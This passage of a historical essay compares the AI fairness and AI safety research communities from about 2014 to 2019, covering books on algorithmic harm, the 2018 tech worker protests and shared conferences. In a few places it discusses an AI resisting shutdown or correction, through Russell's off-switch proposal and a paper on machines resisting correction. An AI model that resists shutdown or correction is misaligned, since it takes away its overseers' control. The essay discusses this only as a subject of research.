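The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained how Russell's proposal would work in *Book Review* (2020) on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people who worried about advanced AI. He imagined asking a robot for paperclips, then shouting and lunging for the off switch when it started turning his dog into them. Russell's robot would treat the lunge as evidence that it had misunderstood him and let him switch it off, as in the off-switch game.

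The robot's starting assumptions about what its owner might want remain a difficulty. It might conclude that she values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she does so only at weekends and values it at 12 cents on weekdays. If its designers never allowed for that pattern, the robot will not discover it however long it watches her. But if they allowed for every conceivable pattern, it could not generalize from what she wanted at one moment, such as 12:08 a.m. on a day in January, to what she wanted at any other. Russell admitted that nobody had a working machine that solved this problem.

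### Software that already judged people

At the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014, participants agreed that they needed stories about wronged individuals. When O'Neil reported this on her blog, mathbabe, one reader asked for examples and another recommended Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), which O'Neil agreed was "a great book".

Pasquale, a law professor, argued that companies were learning more and more about people, while trade secrecy and complexity kept people from learning how companies used that information. In one of his cases, an insurer rejected a couple's application for health insurance because of the wife's prescriptions, an antidepressant that she sometimes took to help her sleep and a blood pressure drug for swollen ankles. The records showed which drugs she had bought but not why, and she had no practical way to correct the impression they gave. Pasquale wanted regulators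 to be able to inspect such systems.

O'Neil had described her book at the workshop, which set off an argument about whether lenders should publish the programs that calculate credit scores. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) begins with Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her. In 2011 the school district fired Wysocki and 205 other teachers for low evaluations. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from a statistical estimate of how much she had improved her pupils' test results.

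O'Neil objected that a class of 25 or 30 is far too small to estimate a teacher's effect. Suppose pupils' yearly progress varies by about 15 points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The average for a class of 25 will then vary by about 15/√25 = 3 points by chance. If a good teacher adds three points, one year's results cannot reliably separate her from an average one. The district also never found out whether it had fired the right people, because it had no later result to check the scores against.

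Wysocki thought her pupils' earlier marks had been inflated. They had arrived with excellent marks from their previous school, but many struggled to read simple sentences. Journalists later found suspiciously many erasures on that school's test papers. Teachers who feared for their jobs or wanted a bonus may have corrected the answers, which would have made honest results the next year look like a decline. An official conceded that the erasures were "suggestive" but not conclusive. Wysocki soon found work in a wealthy Virginia district that did not fire teachers over test scores.

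O'Neil named three marks of a harmful model: opacity, scale and damage. She applied them to the LSI-R, a questionnaire that prisons used to predict whether inmates would reoffend. It was opaque because inmates couldn't see how their answers produced a score, and it had scale because at least 24 states used it. The damage came partly from questions about an inmate's first contact with the police and about relatives' criminal records, which a prosecutor could not have raised in court. In New York, black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 were 4.7 per cent of the population but 40.6 per cent of those the police stopped and frisked, and more than nine in ten of the people stopped were innocent. In some states judges consulted the score when sentencing. A longer sentence could make it harder for someone to find work afterwards, and if they reoffended, the score appeared to have been right.

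O'Neil applied the test loosely. She included some small models because they might grow, and accepted that many people benefit from harmful ones. Her definition therefore depended mostly on damage, and scale mainly explained why the damage was urgent.

Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that public agencies were using new technology to watch and discipline poor people, as poorhouses once had. One of her cases was the child protection score in Allegheny County, which was also the subject of a prize-winning paper at FAT* that year. The county's records covered parents who used public treatment for addiction or mental illness, but not those who paid for private care. In Eubanks's view, the score therefore partly measured poverty. A more accurate score based on the same records would still have that problem.

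Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examined search engines, including a Google search for "black girls" that had returned pornography at the top of the results. She argued that people trusted Google as they would a library, although it was an advertising business, and she called for publicly funded alternatives. She also thought it was no coincidence that people came to believe computers made better decisions just as women and people of colour were first getting some say in decision-making.

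In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code" for systems that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than what they replace. The name refers to the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. In one of her examples, the organisers of a 2016 beauty contest used software as the jury because they expected it to be impartial. Nearly all of the 44 winners it chose were white, and only one had visibly dark skin.

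### What each shelf taught about the other

*Superintelligence* does not discuss algorithmic discrimination, but Bostrom knew about the problem. In a handbook chapter published the same year, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants even though it has no record of their race, perhaps because it uses their former addresses. The omission from a book about machines that could end human history is consistent with his later worry about nearer problems crowding out longer-term ones.

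*The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, accused Bostrom and Tegmark of refusing to engage with technology's history of marginalising people by race or gender. Its best evidence was a passage in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* about courts using AI to scan brains. Tegmark suggested this might bring faster trials and fairer judgments, and raised privacy as the objection. The critic replied that it also mattered whose brains the courts would scan.

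In a chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017) that also covers software bugs, autonomous weapons and jobs, Max Tegmark asked whether a "robojudge" that linked reoffending to race would count as racist. He also mentioned a 2016 study which argued that American risk scores were biased against black defendants. Tegmark used these subjects to argue that people should make AI reliable before giving it more power, so he treated discrimination as one of several early warnings.

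Russell gave present harms more room. His chapter "Misuses of AI" takes up 29 of the 256 pages of the main text, or 11 per cent, and covers surveillance, drones, faked videos and lost jobs as well as algorithmic bias. Current Affairs counted only "a handful of pages" on algorithmic bias. Russell wrote in his preface that AI mattered "not because" it was spreading through the present but because it would dominate the future.

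Alexander thought the present-day material also made the main argument sound normal, and he could imagine his mother reading Russell and nodding along. Russell discusses Facebook, biased algorithms and driverless cars, and traces their faults to systems that do what people tell them instead of what people want. He then says that a superintelligent system would have the same fault. Bostrom had started from outlandish scenarios instead.

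But Alexander doubted that algorithmic bias deserved so much attention. He wrote that the best-known examples amount to a complaint that software cannot satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness, which no human can do either, and that nobody had shown algorithms to be more biased than people in general. The first point is a reasonable description of the dispute over COMPAS, but it doesn't address Wysocki's complaint that her score was unreliable and she could not appeal against it. The comparison with people in general also doesn't address O'Neil's point that a faulty score used by many firms can shut the same people out of all of them, while a prejudiced manager turns applicants away from only one.

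The five books on algorithmic harm are mainly about systems in use, and none sets out Bostrom's argument to answer it. Benjamin came closest to discussing his intellectual circle when she remarked that people who dream of a posthuman future assume that "we have all had a chance to be human". She was objecting to the priorities of movements such as transhumanism, in which Bostrom had been prominent, and left open whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Some reviewers were blunter. One, reviewing *Weapons of Math Destruction* for Comment in *The Devil You Don't Know*, called the armed robots of the *Terminator* films "a distraction" from software that does harm without being conscious. O'Neil's own introduction and first chapter contain no such attack.

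The books on advanced AI explained why a machine might resist being switched off, but covered little about what a rejected borrower or a fired teacher could do. Someone who read only the other five would learn about courts, welfare offices and search engines, and might think that fear of superintelligence came from films. Readers of both O'Neil and Russell might have noticed how closely Wysocki's case resembled the problem Russell described. The school district rewarded a measure of learning instead of learning itself, and probably got altered test papers as a result. Russell proposed a machine that stays unsure of its goal, but the Washington teachers needed someone with the authority to overrule a score.

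### Readers, endorsements and influence

*Superintelligence* was an unlikely success. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the book had reached the top 25 of the New York Times list of nonfiction e-books. Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The bookseller NHBS quotes praise from The Economist and the Financial Times, along with the Sunday Telegraph's verdict that it was "a damn hard read". Some AI researchers were unmoved. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion.

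The effect of Bostrom's book on what people did is harder to establish. Musk promised FLI $10 million about five months after his tweet about the book, so it may have influenced him, but the reason he gave was that leading researchers supported the work. Russell, the movement's most valuable ally among computer scientists, had by his own account decided by 2013, before the book came out, that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he gave a public talk about it in London that November. Current Affairs quotes Hillary Clinton's memoir as evidence of how far the fear had spread, but Clinton wrote that visits to Silicon Valley had alarmed her and did not credit a book. The magazine also says that Bostrom and Tegmark were both on Barack Obama's list of the best books of 2018, but the list included only Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

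*Human Compatible* has the clearest evidence of having changed someone's mind. Judea Pearl, a leading AI researcher, wrote that it "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". His statement is a publisher's endorsement, meant to sell the book, but it is specific and in his own name. Yoshua Bengio, whom *Current Affairs* listed among researchers with minimal concern about superintelligence, also called the book essential reading. The endorsements from Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees are weaker evidence, because the two had co-founded a safety institute years earlier. Alexander valued the book partly as proof that a top scientist now thought AI safety worth writing about. People already interested in the subject also helped spread its argument, for example through *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

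*Weapons of Math Destruction* was longlisted for the 2016 National Book Award. A reviewer for the legal website Jotwell expected legal scholars to benefit most from the book's memorable label and three-part test for identifying worrying algorithms. O'Neil had wanted to enlist fellow mathematicians since she started her blog, and she later founded a company that audits algorithms.

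## The tech worker protests of 2018

The popular books mostly addressed people who had no say in how companies built their software. Engineers had some, and in 2018 thousands of them used it to protest against their own employers. They objected to working for the Pentagon and the immigration authorities, to working on censorship in China, and to how their companies treated women. Few of their complaints were about biased scores or superintelligent machines. Many fairness and safety researchers worked for the same companies or hoped to influence them, and their reactions to the protests show how they thought a researcher should deal with a powerful employer.

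### From Project Maven to the advisory council

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). Its software searched drone footage and labelled objects for human analysts to examine. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping to build it. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology.

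Google's managers called the work "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But by mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen had resigned, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision (Gizmodo, 2018). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

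On 7 June Google published its AI Principles. They listed seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias, and some applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and technology that violates human rights. But Google would still work with the military, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a study from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

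Workers elsewhere had less success. In June, while the Trump administration was separating immigrant children from their parents, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce petitioned their companies to stop working for the immigration authorities. The New York Times reported that more than 100 people had at first signed the Microsoft letter, which called for the company to end its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. Microsoft's chief executive replied that the company supplied ICE only with services such as email and document management, and Microsoft kept the contract.

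In August journalists revealed Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter asking for more information and a say in such decisions, according to the New York Times. Two of them wrote anonymously that opposing one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November more than 700 employees signed a public letter, timed to coincide with protests by Amnesty International. Google's chief executive defended Dragonfly as "exploratory", and in July 2019 the company told a Senate committee that it had ended the project.

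The largest protest was the walkout of 1 November 2018, when 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The organisers made five demands, including an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which makes workers take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google soon ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment but not for discrimination, and it did not give employees a seat on the board. Facebook, eBay, Airbnb and Square made similar changes to their arbitration rules.

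On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on its AI Principles. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. None of the eight came from a safety institute, so the safety community lost no direct influence when the council ended.

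### Whittaker and AI Now

Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google and co-directed AI Now, helped organise both the opposition to Maven and the walkout. A month after the walkout, Whittaker and her colleagues published AI Now's 2018 report, in which they treated organised workers as one of the few effective checks on technology companies. They noted that engineers have unusual bargaining power and that the government was doing little to regulate their employers.

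Whittaker and colleagues put much less trust in ethical codes. They cited an experiment that found no difference between the decisions of engineers told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and those of a control group. They also pointed to Dragonfly. Google had just promised not to build technology that violated human rights, but outsiders had no way to enforce that promise.

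The report therefore called for workers to have the right to know what they were working on and to refuse work without punishment, and for companies to protect those who organised or who disclosed wrongdoing in the public interest. The right to know matters because an engineer who improves an image recogniser cannot refuse military work if nobody tells her that the Pentagon is using it. Whistleblowers had set off much of the year's activism by giving journalists information that outside researchers could not get.

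AI Now's support for the protests followed from its doubts about mathematical definitions of fairness. Whittaker and colleagues reported that ICE had altered its risk assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. The altered software satisfies statistical parity because it makes the same recommendation for every group. A better formula would not address an engineer's objection to this use, so the engineer needs the power to stop the work.

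In April 2019 Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, told colleagues that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker said that just after the advisory council collapsed, managers told her that to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Google denied retaliating. Whittaker left in July. If her account is right, she lacked the protection her own report had recommended, even though she was a well-known researcher with thousands of supporters inside the company.

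### Working for the companies they criticised

Many fairness researchers worked for these companies or took their money. Google and Facebook had helped pay for the first FAT* conference. These ties left the researchers open to the charge that they made the companies look responsible without changing what the companies did.

Kate Crawford signed an open letter against Maven that also criticised similar military contracts at Microsoft and Amazon, and she gave Microsoft Research as one of her affiliations. Whittaker had also criticised her own employer. But both were prominent, and a company that punished them could expect bad publicity, which gave them more protection than a junior researcher had.

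Whittaker and colleagues also accepted part of the charge. In 2018 IBM, Google, Microsoft and Facebook released or announced tools for finding or reducing bias, and IBM's included nine algorithms from researchers in the FAT/ML community. Whittaker and colleagues warned that companies could use these "academically credible" methods to claim that they had solved the problem and so avoid more expensive reforms. On this view, a fairness researcher could help a company's public relations by publishing a useful method, even if the company had never paid her.

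FAccT did not act against a sponsor until early 2021, when it suspended Google's sponsorship after the company had forced out both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The safety community was campaigning on military AI before the Google employees were. In July 2015 FLI published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. Stuart Russell argued for an international ban and helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones pick out and kill people. In April 2018 about 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They called it off when the university promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

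FLI announced its own pledge on 18 July 2018, six weeks after Google published its AI Principles. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories. *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals by early August. DeepMind signed, as did its three founders individually. Security Solutions Media also named Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, as a signatory.

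But the pledge would not have stopped Maven. FLI defined an autonomous weapon as one that kills without a person making the final decision, and it excluded existing drones because people controlled them. An engineer could have signed the pledge and continued labelling drone footage. The pledge was easier to sign because it asked companies to renounce weapons that most of them were not building, whereas the Google employees wanted their company to give up an existing contract. It could still be useful if it made such weapons disreputable before anyone had an interest in selling them, as Max Tegmark hoped when he compared them to bioweapons.

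Members of both communities supported the Google employees. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, released a letter by Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani. Asaro had an FLI grant and had attended the first AI Now symposium, and Irani had once worked for Google. More than 90 academics had signed when the letter appeared, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures.

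Asaro, Suchman and Irani combined fairness researchers' concern about profiling with safety researchers' concern about losing human control. They wrote that the United States had chosen some drone targets from patterns of behaviour seen in surveillance footage, and had sometimes counted every adult man as a militant. A more accurate image recogniser would not correct that. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to remove the people who checked it. An armed drone might then need only a small change to kill on its own.

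ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* displays the first 100 names. They include Crawford, Frank Pasquale and Hal Daumé from the fairness side. Bart Selman, a founding investigator of CHAI, also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Toby Walsh, who both supported FLI's weapons pledge. Jeffrey Sachs, an outside fellow of the ethics unit at DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google, signed too. Russell is not among the first 100, but this is little evidence of his view of Maven, since more than a thousand others signed.

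Individual FLI members signed, and FLI itself published *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*, which described the protest sympathetically and told readers where they could sign. MIRI, FHI and CHAI do not seem to have taken an institutional position on Maven, Dragonfly or the walkout. Not much can be inferred from this, because most of their staff did not work for the companies concerned, and there is no evidence that they kept quiet to protect their relations with Google.

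### Influence from inside

Safety researchers had a reason to want good relations with AI companies. They expected one of those companies, or a similar one, to build the first very powerful systems. A method for controlling such a system would be useless unless its builders adopted it, and those builders were more likely to listen to trusted colleagues than to opponents. Researchers outside the company might not learn that the system existed until it was finished.

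Jade Leung of FHI's Center for the Governance of AI made a related argument to an effective altruism audience in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). She argued that governments were too slow and knew too little to design the first rules for advanced AI, while companies had the expertise, worked across borders and wanted to avoid badly written regulation. She gave the example of firms that make DNA to order, which had started screening customers for malicious purposes before this became US government policy. She accepted that companies cannot pass laws and that outsiders are better at checking whether companies keep their promises.

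Leung also relied on pressure from workers and the public. She said Google, Amazon and Microsoft had responded to the recent protests because they stood to lose customers and employees. The cooperative approach therefore depended partly on others being willing to confront the companies. When her host said it was "a little weird" for ordinary engineers to set so much policy, she was unsure how much to conclude from a few cases. She had earlier been sceptical that technical researchers could change a company's strategy, and she thought some companies would ignore ethical concerns because they could get away with it.

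Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued for talking to the armed forces as well. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he said that AI employees were realising they were political agents, but he worried that dealing with the military at all was becoming taboo. If the United States and China one day sent swarms of autonomous drones into the South China Sea, he said, researchers would want to advise them on safety, but officers might not listen to people who had always treated them as adversaries.

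That is a reasonable argument for conversation, but unless researchers decide beforehand what they will refuse to do, they can use it to justify staying involved in almost anything for the sake of influence. Somebody working on Maven could also have said that the Pentagon would build the software anyway and that a careful engineer should be there when it did.

The objection that this approach gives up leverage is strongest when a company knows its researchers will never leave, because it can then ignore their advice with little consequence. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because companies did not have enough of them. Belfield explained the protesters' success in similar terms. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company could not easily replace them. In a small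 British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

If a contract is worth $10 million in profit and each specialist who resigns costs $500,000 to replace, twenty resignations would cancel the profit, so a believable threat of twenty might stop the contract. If universities trained many more specialists and a replacement cost only $100,000, it would take a hundred resignations. Belfield warned that specialists could become cheaper to replace in this way, although growing demand might offset the extra supply. He also noted that few technology workers had unions and that many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

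Belfield worked at a safety institute, and he treated FAT/ML, AI Now and FLI as parts of one "AI community" that could bargain with companies. His paper is good evidence that not all safety researchers preferred quiet persuasion. Not all fairness researchers preferred protest either, since many stayed in company research groups and tried to improve products through methods and documentation. The institutions differed more clearly, with AI Now calling for organised pressure on employers and FLI asking company leaders to make a joint pledge.

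Google's workers won their fight over Maven, but in February 2025 the company removed the commitment on weapons from its AI Principles. The following year it signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon despite opposition from employees, whose leverage now appeared limited, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

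## How far the two communities overlapped

Fairness and safety researchers shared employers and large conferences, and a White House report covered both subjects in the same chapter. How separate the two communities were depends on what one counts. One can count shared members, meaning people with a documented record in both, such as papers, posts, grants or organising work. These people can carry knowledge between the communities, but a record may be only a single day at a symposium. Opinions are not evidence of membership, since someone can fear superintelligence without having worked with a safety researcher.

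Shared events show who had a chance to talk, but not whether they did. Co-authors have to agree on a text, so joint papers are stronger evidence, but joint papers don't capture conversation or advice. Mutual citation shows that researchers on each side at least knew of the other's work, but a citation can be shallow, as Crawford and Calo's reference to the paper on interruptible machines was.

### AIES

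The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) was the closest the two communities came to a shared meeting. Two associations of computer scientists founded it, and it first met in New Orleans in February 2018, three weeks before the first FAT* conference. It sold out with more than 300 registrations, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

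AIES's founders had closer ties to the safety community than to FAT/ML. The conference's *Program Guide* (2018) lists Huw Price, the academic director of Leverhulme CFI, as one of four programme chairs, alongside Francesca Rossi of IBM, the economist Jason Furman and the law professor Gary Marchant. Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Victoria Krakovna were on the programme committee, but none of the best-known FAT/ML organisers was. The sponsors included FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term survival. AIES and FAT* shared no sponsors that year, although DeepMind, whose ethics unit paid for a reception at AIES, had the same parent company as Google, which sponsored FAT*.

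On the first full day, a session on value alignment ran from 10:15 to 11:15, and one on bias and fairness followed in the same room. Furman chaired both. In each session, four authors spoke for ten minutes each and then formed a panel for the last twenty minutes. The alignment and fairness authors therefore discussed their work on separate panels, although anyone who stayed in the room heard both.

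"Value alignment" also covered more than the safety community's usual subject. One of the four papers was about a robot that learns social norms for moving around people. Only Ryan Carey's was clearly about keeping control of a machine. He examined how a machine built on the Berkeley group's ideas might still resist correction.

The second meeting was in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists 34 talks and 35 shorter presentations. Judging by their titles, about 20 of these 69 papers, or 29 per cent, were about fairness, bias or discrimination. Four, or 6 per cent, were about safety, if we include one on competition between AI developers and one on inferring what people want from their behaviour. The other two had "AI alignment" in the title. These counts are rough because titles don't always show a paper's subject. FLI and the Berkeley charity were again among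 the sponsors, so safety funders were helping to pay for a meeting with far more fairness papers than safety papers.

The committee had become more mixed by then. Solon Barocas, who co-founded FAT/ML, served on it with Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Andrew Selbst was an auxiliary reviewer. But in their *Call for Papers* the organisers still listed "Value alignment and AI safety" and "Fairness and transparency in AI systems" as separate topics. Judging again by titles, no session of talks in either year included both a paper on alignment and one on fairness. The poster sessions did mix them, so authors from the two fields could talk to each other there.

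One paper presented in Honolulu, "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness", applied a method from safety research to a fairness problem. The Google researchers asked whether a program's rating of a comment changes if somebody replaces "gay" with "straight". They treated the replacement as a small disturbance that a robust program should ignore.

In February 2020, just after the period, the AIES conference combined the two subjects in a session called "Fairness and Value Alignment" (EasyChair, 2020). The first speakers had used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a rude boy and a polite one, to train programs to recognise acceptable behaviour.

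Researchers could attend both communities' conferences, but doing so was tiring. In 2019, AIES ended in Honolulu the day before FAT* opened in Atlanta, about 7,000 kilometres away. Deborah Raji had co-written papers for both conferences.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. The Future of Life Institute reported at the time that the companies planned to invite academics and non-profit organisations onto the partnership's board.

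By the end of 2017, both fairness institutes and at least four of the five safety institutes in this history were members of the Partnership on AI. Data and Society, FHI and Leverhulme CFI joined in May, along with Upturn, the group run by David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop. AI Now, CHAI and FLI were among 21 new members later that year, which brought the total to 53.

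The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Data & Society joined for different reasons. According to FHI, Nick Bostrom said the institute was delighted to expand its "collaborations on AI safety". Data & Society (2017) wrote that "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" surrounded AI, and offered research into how people used it in particular places.

The Partnership divided its work into seven themes, including "Safety-critical AI" and "Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI". Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* noted that several of the themes closely followed FLI's Asilomar Principles. Heer (2018), a member of the fairness group, recalled that the members held their first general meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and then answered surveys about what to do first. As a result, the Partnership set up three working groups, one each on safety, fairness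 and jobs.

Partnership on AI's fairness group had 70 representatives and first met in London in the spring of 2018. Its chairs were Verity Harding of DeepMind's ethics unit and Ed Felten, according to *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. The safety group met in San Francisco on 24 May. Its chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft, according to *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco*. The groups shared no chairs, and it is unclear how many people, if any, sat on both.

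But some of their questions were very similar. In *Safety-Critical AI*, a charter published that August, the Partnership on AI's safety group asked who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, and how users and regulators should influence designers' choices. The organisers of the last FAT/ML workshop were asking who should decide what is fair. Neither group of engineers could answer its question alone, and lawyers and social scientists could offer both much the same expertise.

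### People with a record in both

At least ten people had a documented role on both sides between 2014 and 2019. Adrian Weller probably had the fullest record. He led Leverhulme CFI's work on trust and transparency, held an FLI grant and helped organise the reliability workshops at machine learning conferences. He also researched fairness. At NIPS in 2017, he and Krishna Gummadi's team in Germany proposed a definition under which a system treats a group fairly if the group would not prefer the decisions another group receives. At AIES the following year, he and Gummadi presented a method for finding news posts on which readers of opposing politics agree.

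Rossi had papers on both safety and fairness at AIES 2018. In the alignment session, she and her colleagues considered how a machine should weigh people's preferences against ethical principles. Her poster with Biplav Srivastava was about rating AI systems for bias. They wanted ratings that could be combined, because a company may build a product from several other companies' AI services.

McKane Andrus had papers on both fairness and safety at the AIES conference in Honolulu. Andrus, Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield wrote about "silly rules", which have little direct effect on anyone's welfare. They argued that such rules are useful because people can see whether others enforce them and judge from that whether the group would enforce its important rules too. A machine that has to fit into human society may need to understand this. Andrus's other paper, with Thomas Gilbert,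 was about how to measure people justly, and was in the same session as Raji and Buolamwini's audit of face analysis software.

Eckersley's record was mostly institutional. He helped chair the Partnership on AI's safety group and became its director of research in September 2018, as the Partnership announced. In April 2019 the Partnership published a report on the serious shortcomings of risk scores in American courts, one of the fairness community's central subjects. A few months earlier, he and Sky Croeser had spoken at AIES about what designers of AI could learn from theories of parenting.

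The other six had narrower records, at least on one side:

| Person | Fairness and accountability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Co-wrote *Fairness Without Demographics* | FLI grant, reliability workshops |
| Silvia Chiappa | Fairness research at DeepMind | Co-organised a Safe Machine Learning workshop |
| Ryan Calo | *Nature* article with Kate Crawford | Advised on FLI's research priorities |
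| Gillian Hadfield | Chaired the fairness session at AIES 2019 | Two alignment papers at AIES 2019 |
| Peter Asaro | First AI Now symposium | FLI grant |
| Manuela Veloso | First AI Now symposium | FLI grant |

Hadfield, Asaro and Veloso are the weakest cases of overlap, since chairing a session or attending a symposium is not research. Calo, a stronger case, argued in an invited lecture at AIES 2019 that the words people choose for AI favour particular policies. In his view, "killer robot" encourages governments to restrict a weapon, while "ethics" and "governance" subtly suggest that government should do less. Both communities used some of these terms.

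The list is certainly incomplete, because it depends on which programmes and author lists have survived and who looks through them. None of the ten people on it is known to have organised a FAT/ML workshop or worked for MIRI or FHI. The people who knew both fields were mostly university professors, company researchers and lawyers outside both communities' inner circles.

### Who writes with whom

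Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted joint work on a much larger scale, but for a later period. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model check the results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

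They then gave each paper a score, the number of matching safety terms divided by the total number of matching terms. A paper that matched three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up their papers.

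Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that 83.1 per cent of links between co-authors joined two people from the same field. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. These three figures are consistent with 469 of every 1,000 links joining two safety researchers, 362 joining two ethics researchers and 169 joining one of each. If people in groups of these sizes chose co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 per cent of links would stay within one field.

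But this calculation works only if every author is classed as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller used the 4,564 authors with at least two papers for this analysis, and 51 per cent of them were mixed. The calculation must therefore have left the mixed authors out or assigned them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1 per cent covers only the specialists and excludes the half of the sample most likely to connect them. Some mixed authors may have done little to connect anyone, since a single paper with one term from the other list was enough to class an author as mixed.

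Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of these chains. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few people writing a great many papers. The length of the chains is better evidence of a gap, since only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

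Roytburg and Miller showed that the separation between the two communities was unlikely to be due to chance, but they did not compare it with the separation between other neighbouring fields. The gap may be ordinary, because scientists usually write papers with people in their own laboratory or specialism. Researchers in computer vision and in robotics, for example, might also write mostly with others in their own field.

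Their study alone cannot show what held before 2020, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the work that shaped both communities. It also leaves out technical reports and preprints, which safety researchers relied on heavily in the earlier years. The earlier figure could have been higher, because large language models had not yet given both fields the same systems to study. It could also have been lower, because the public quarrels of the 2020s had not yet damaged relations.

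### What they wrote about

Researchers who never write together may still be studying the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two papers were. One of them also read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

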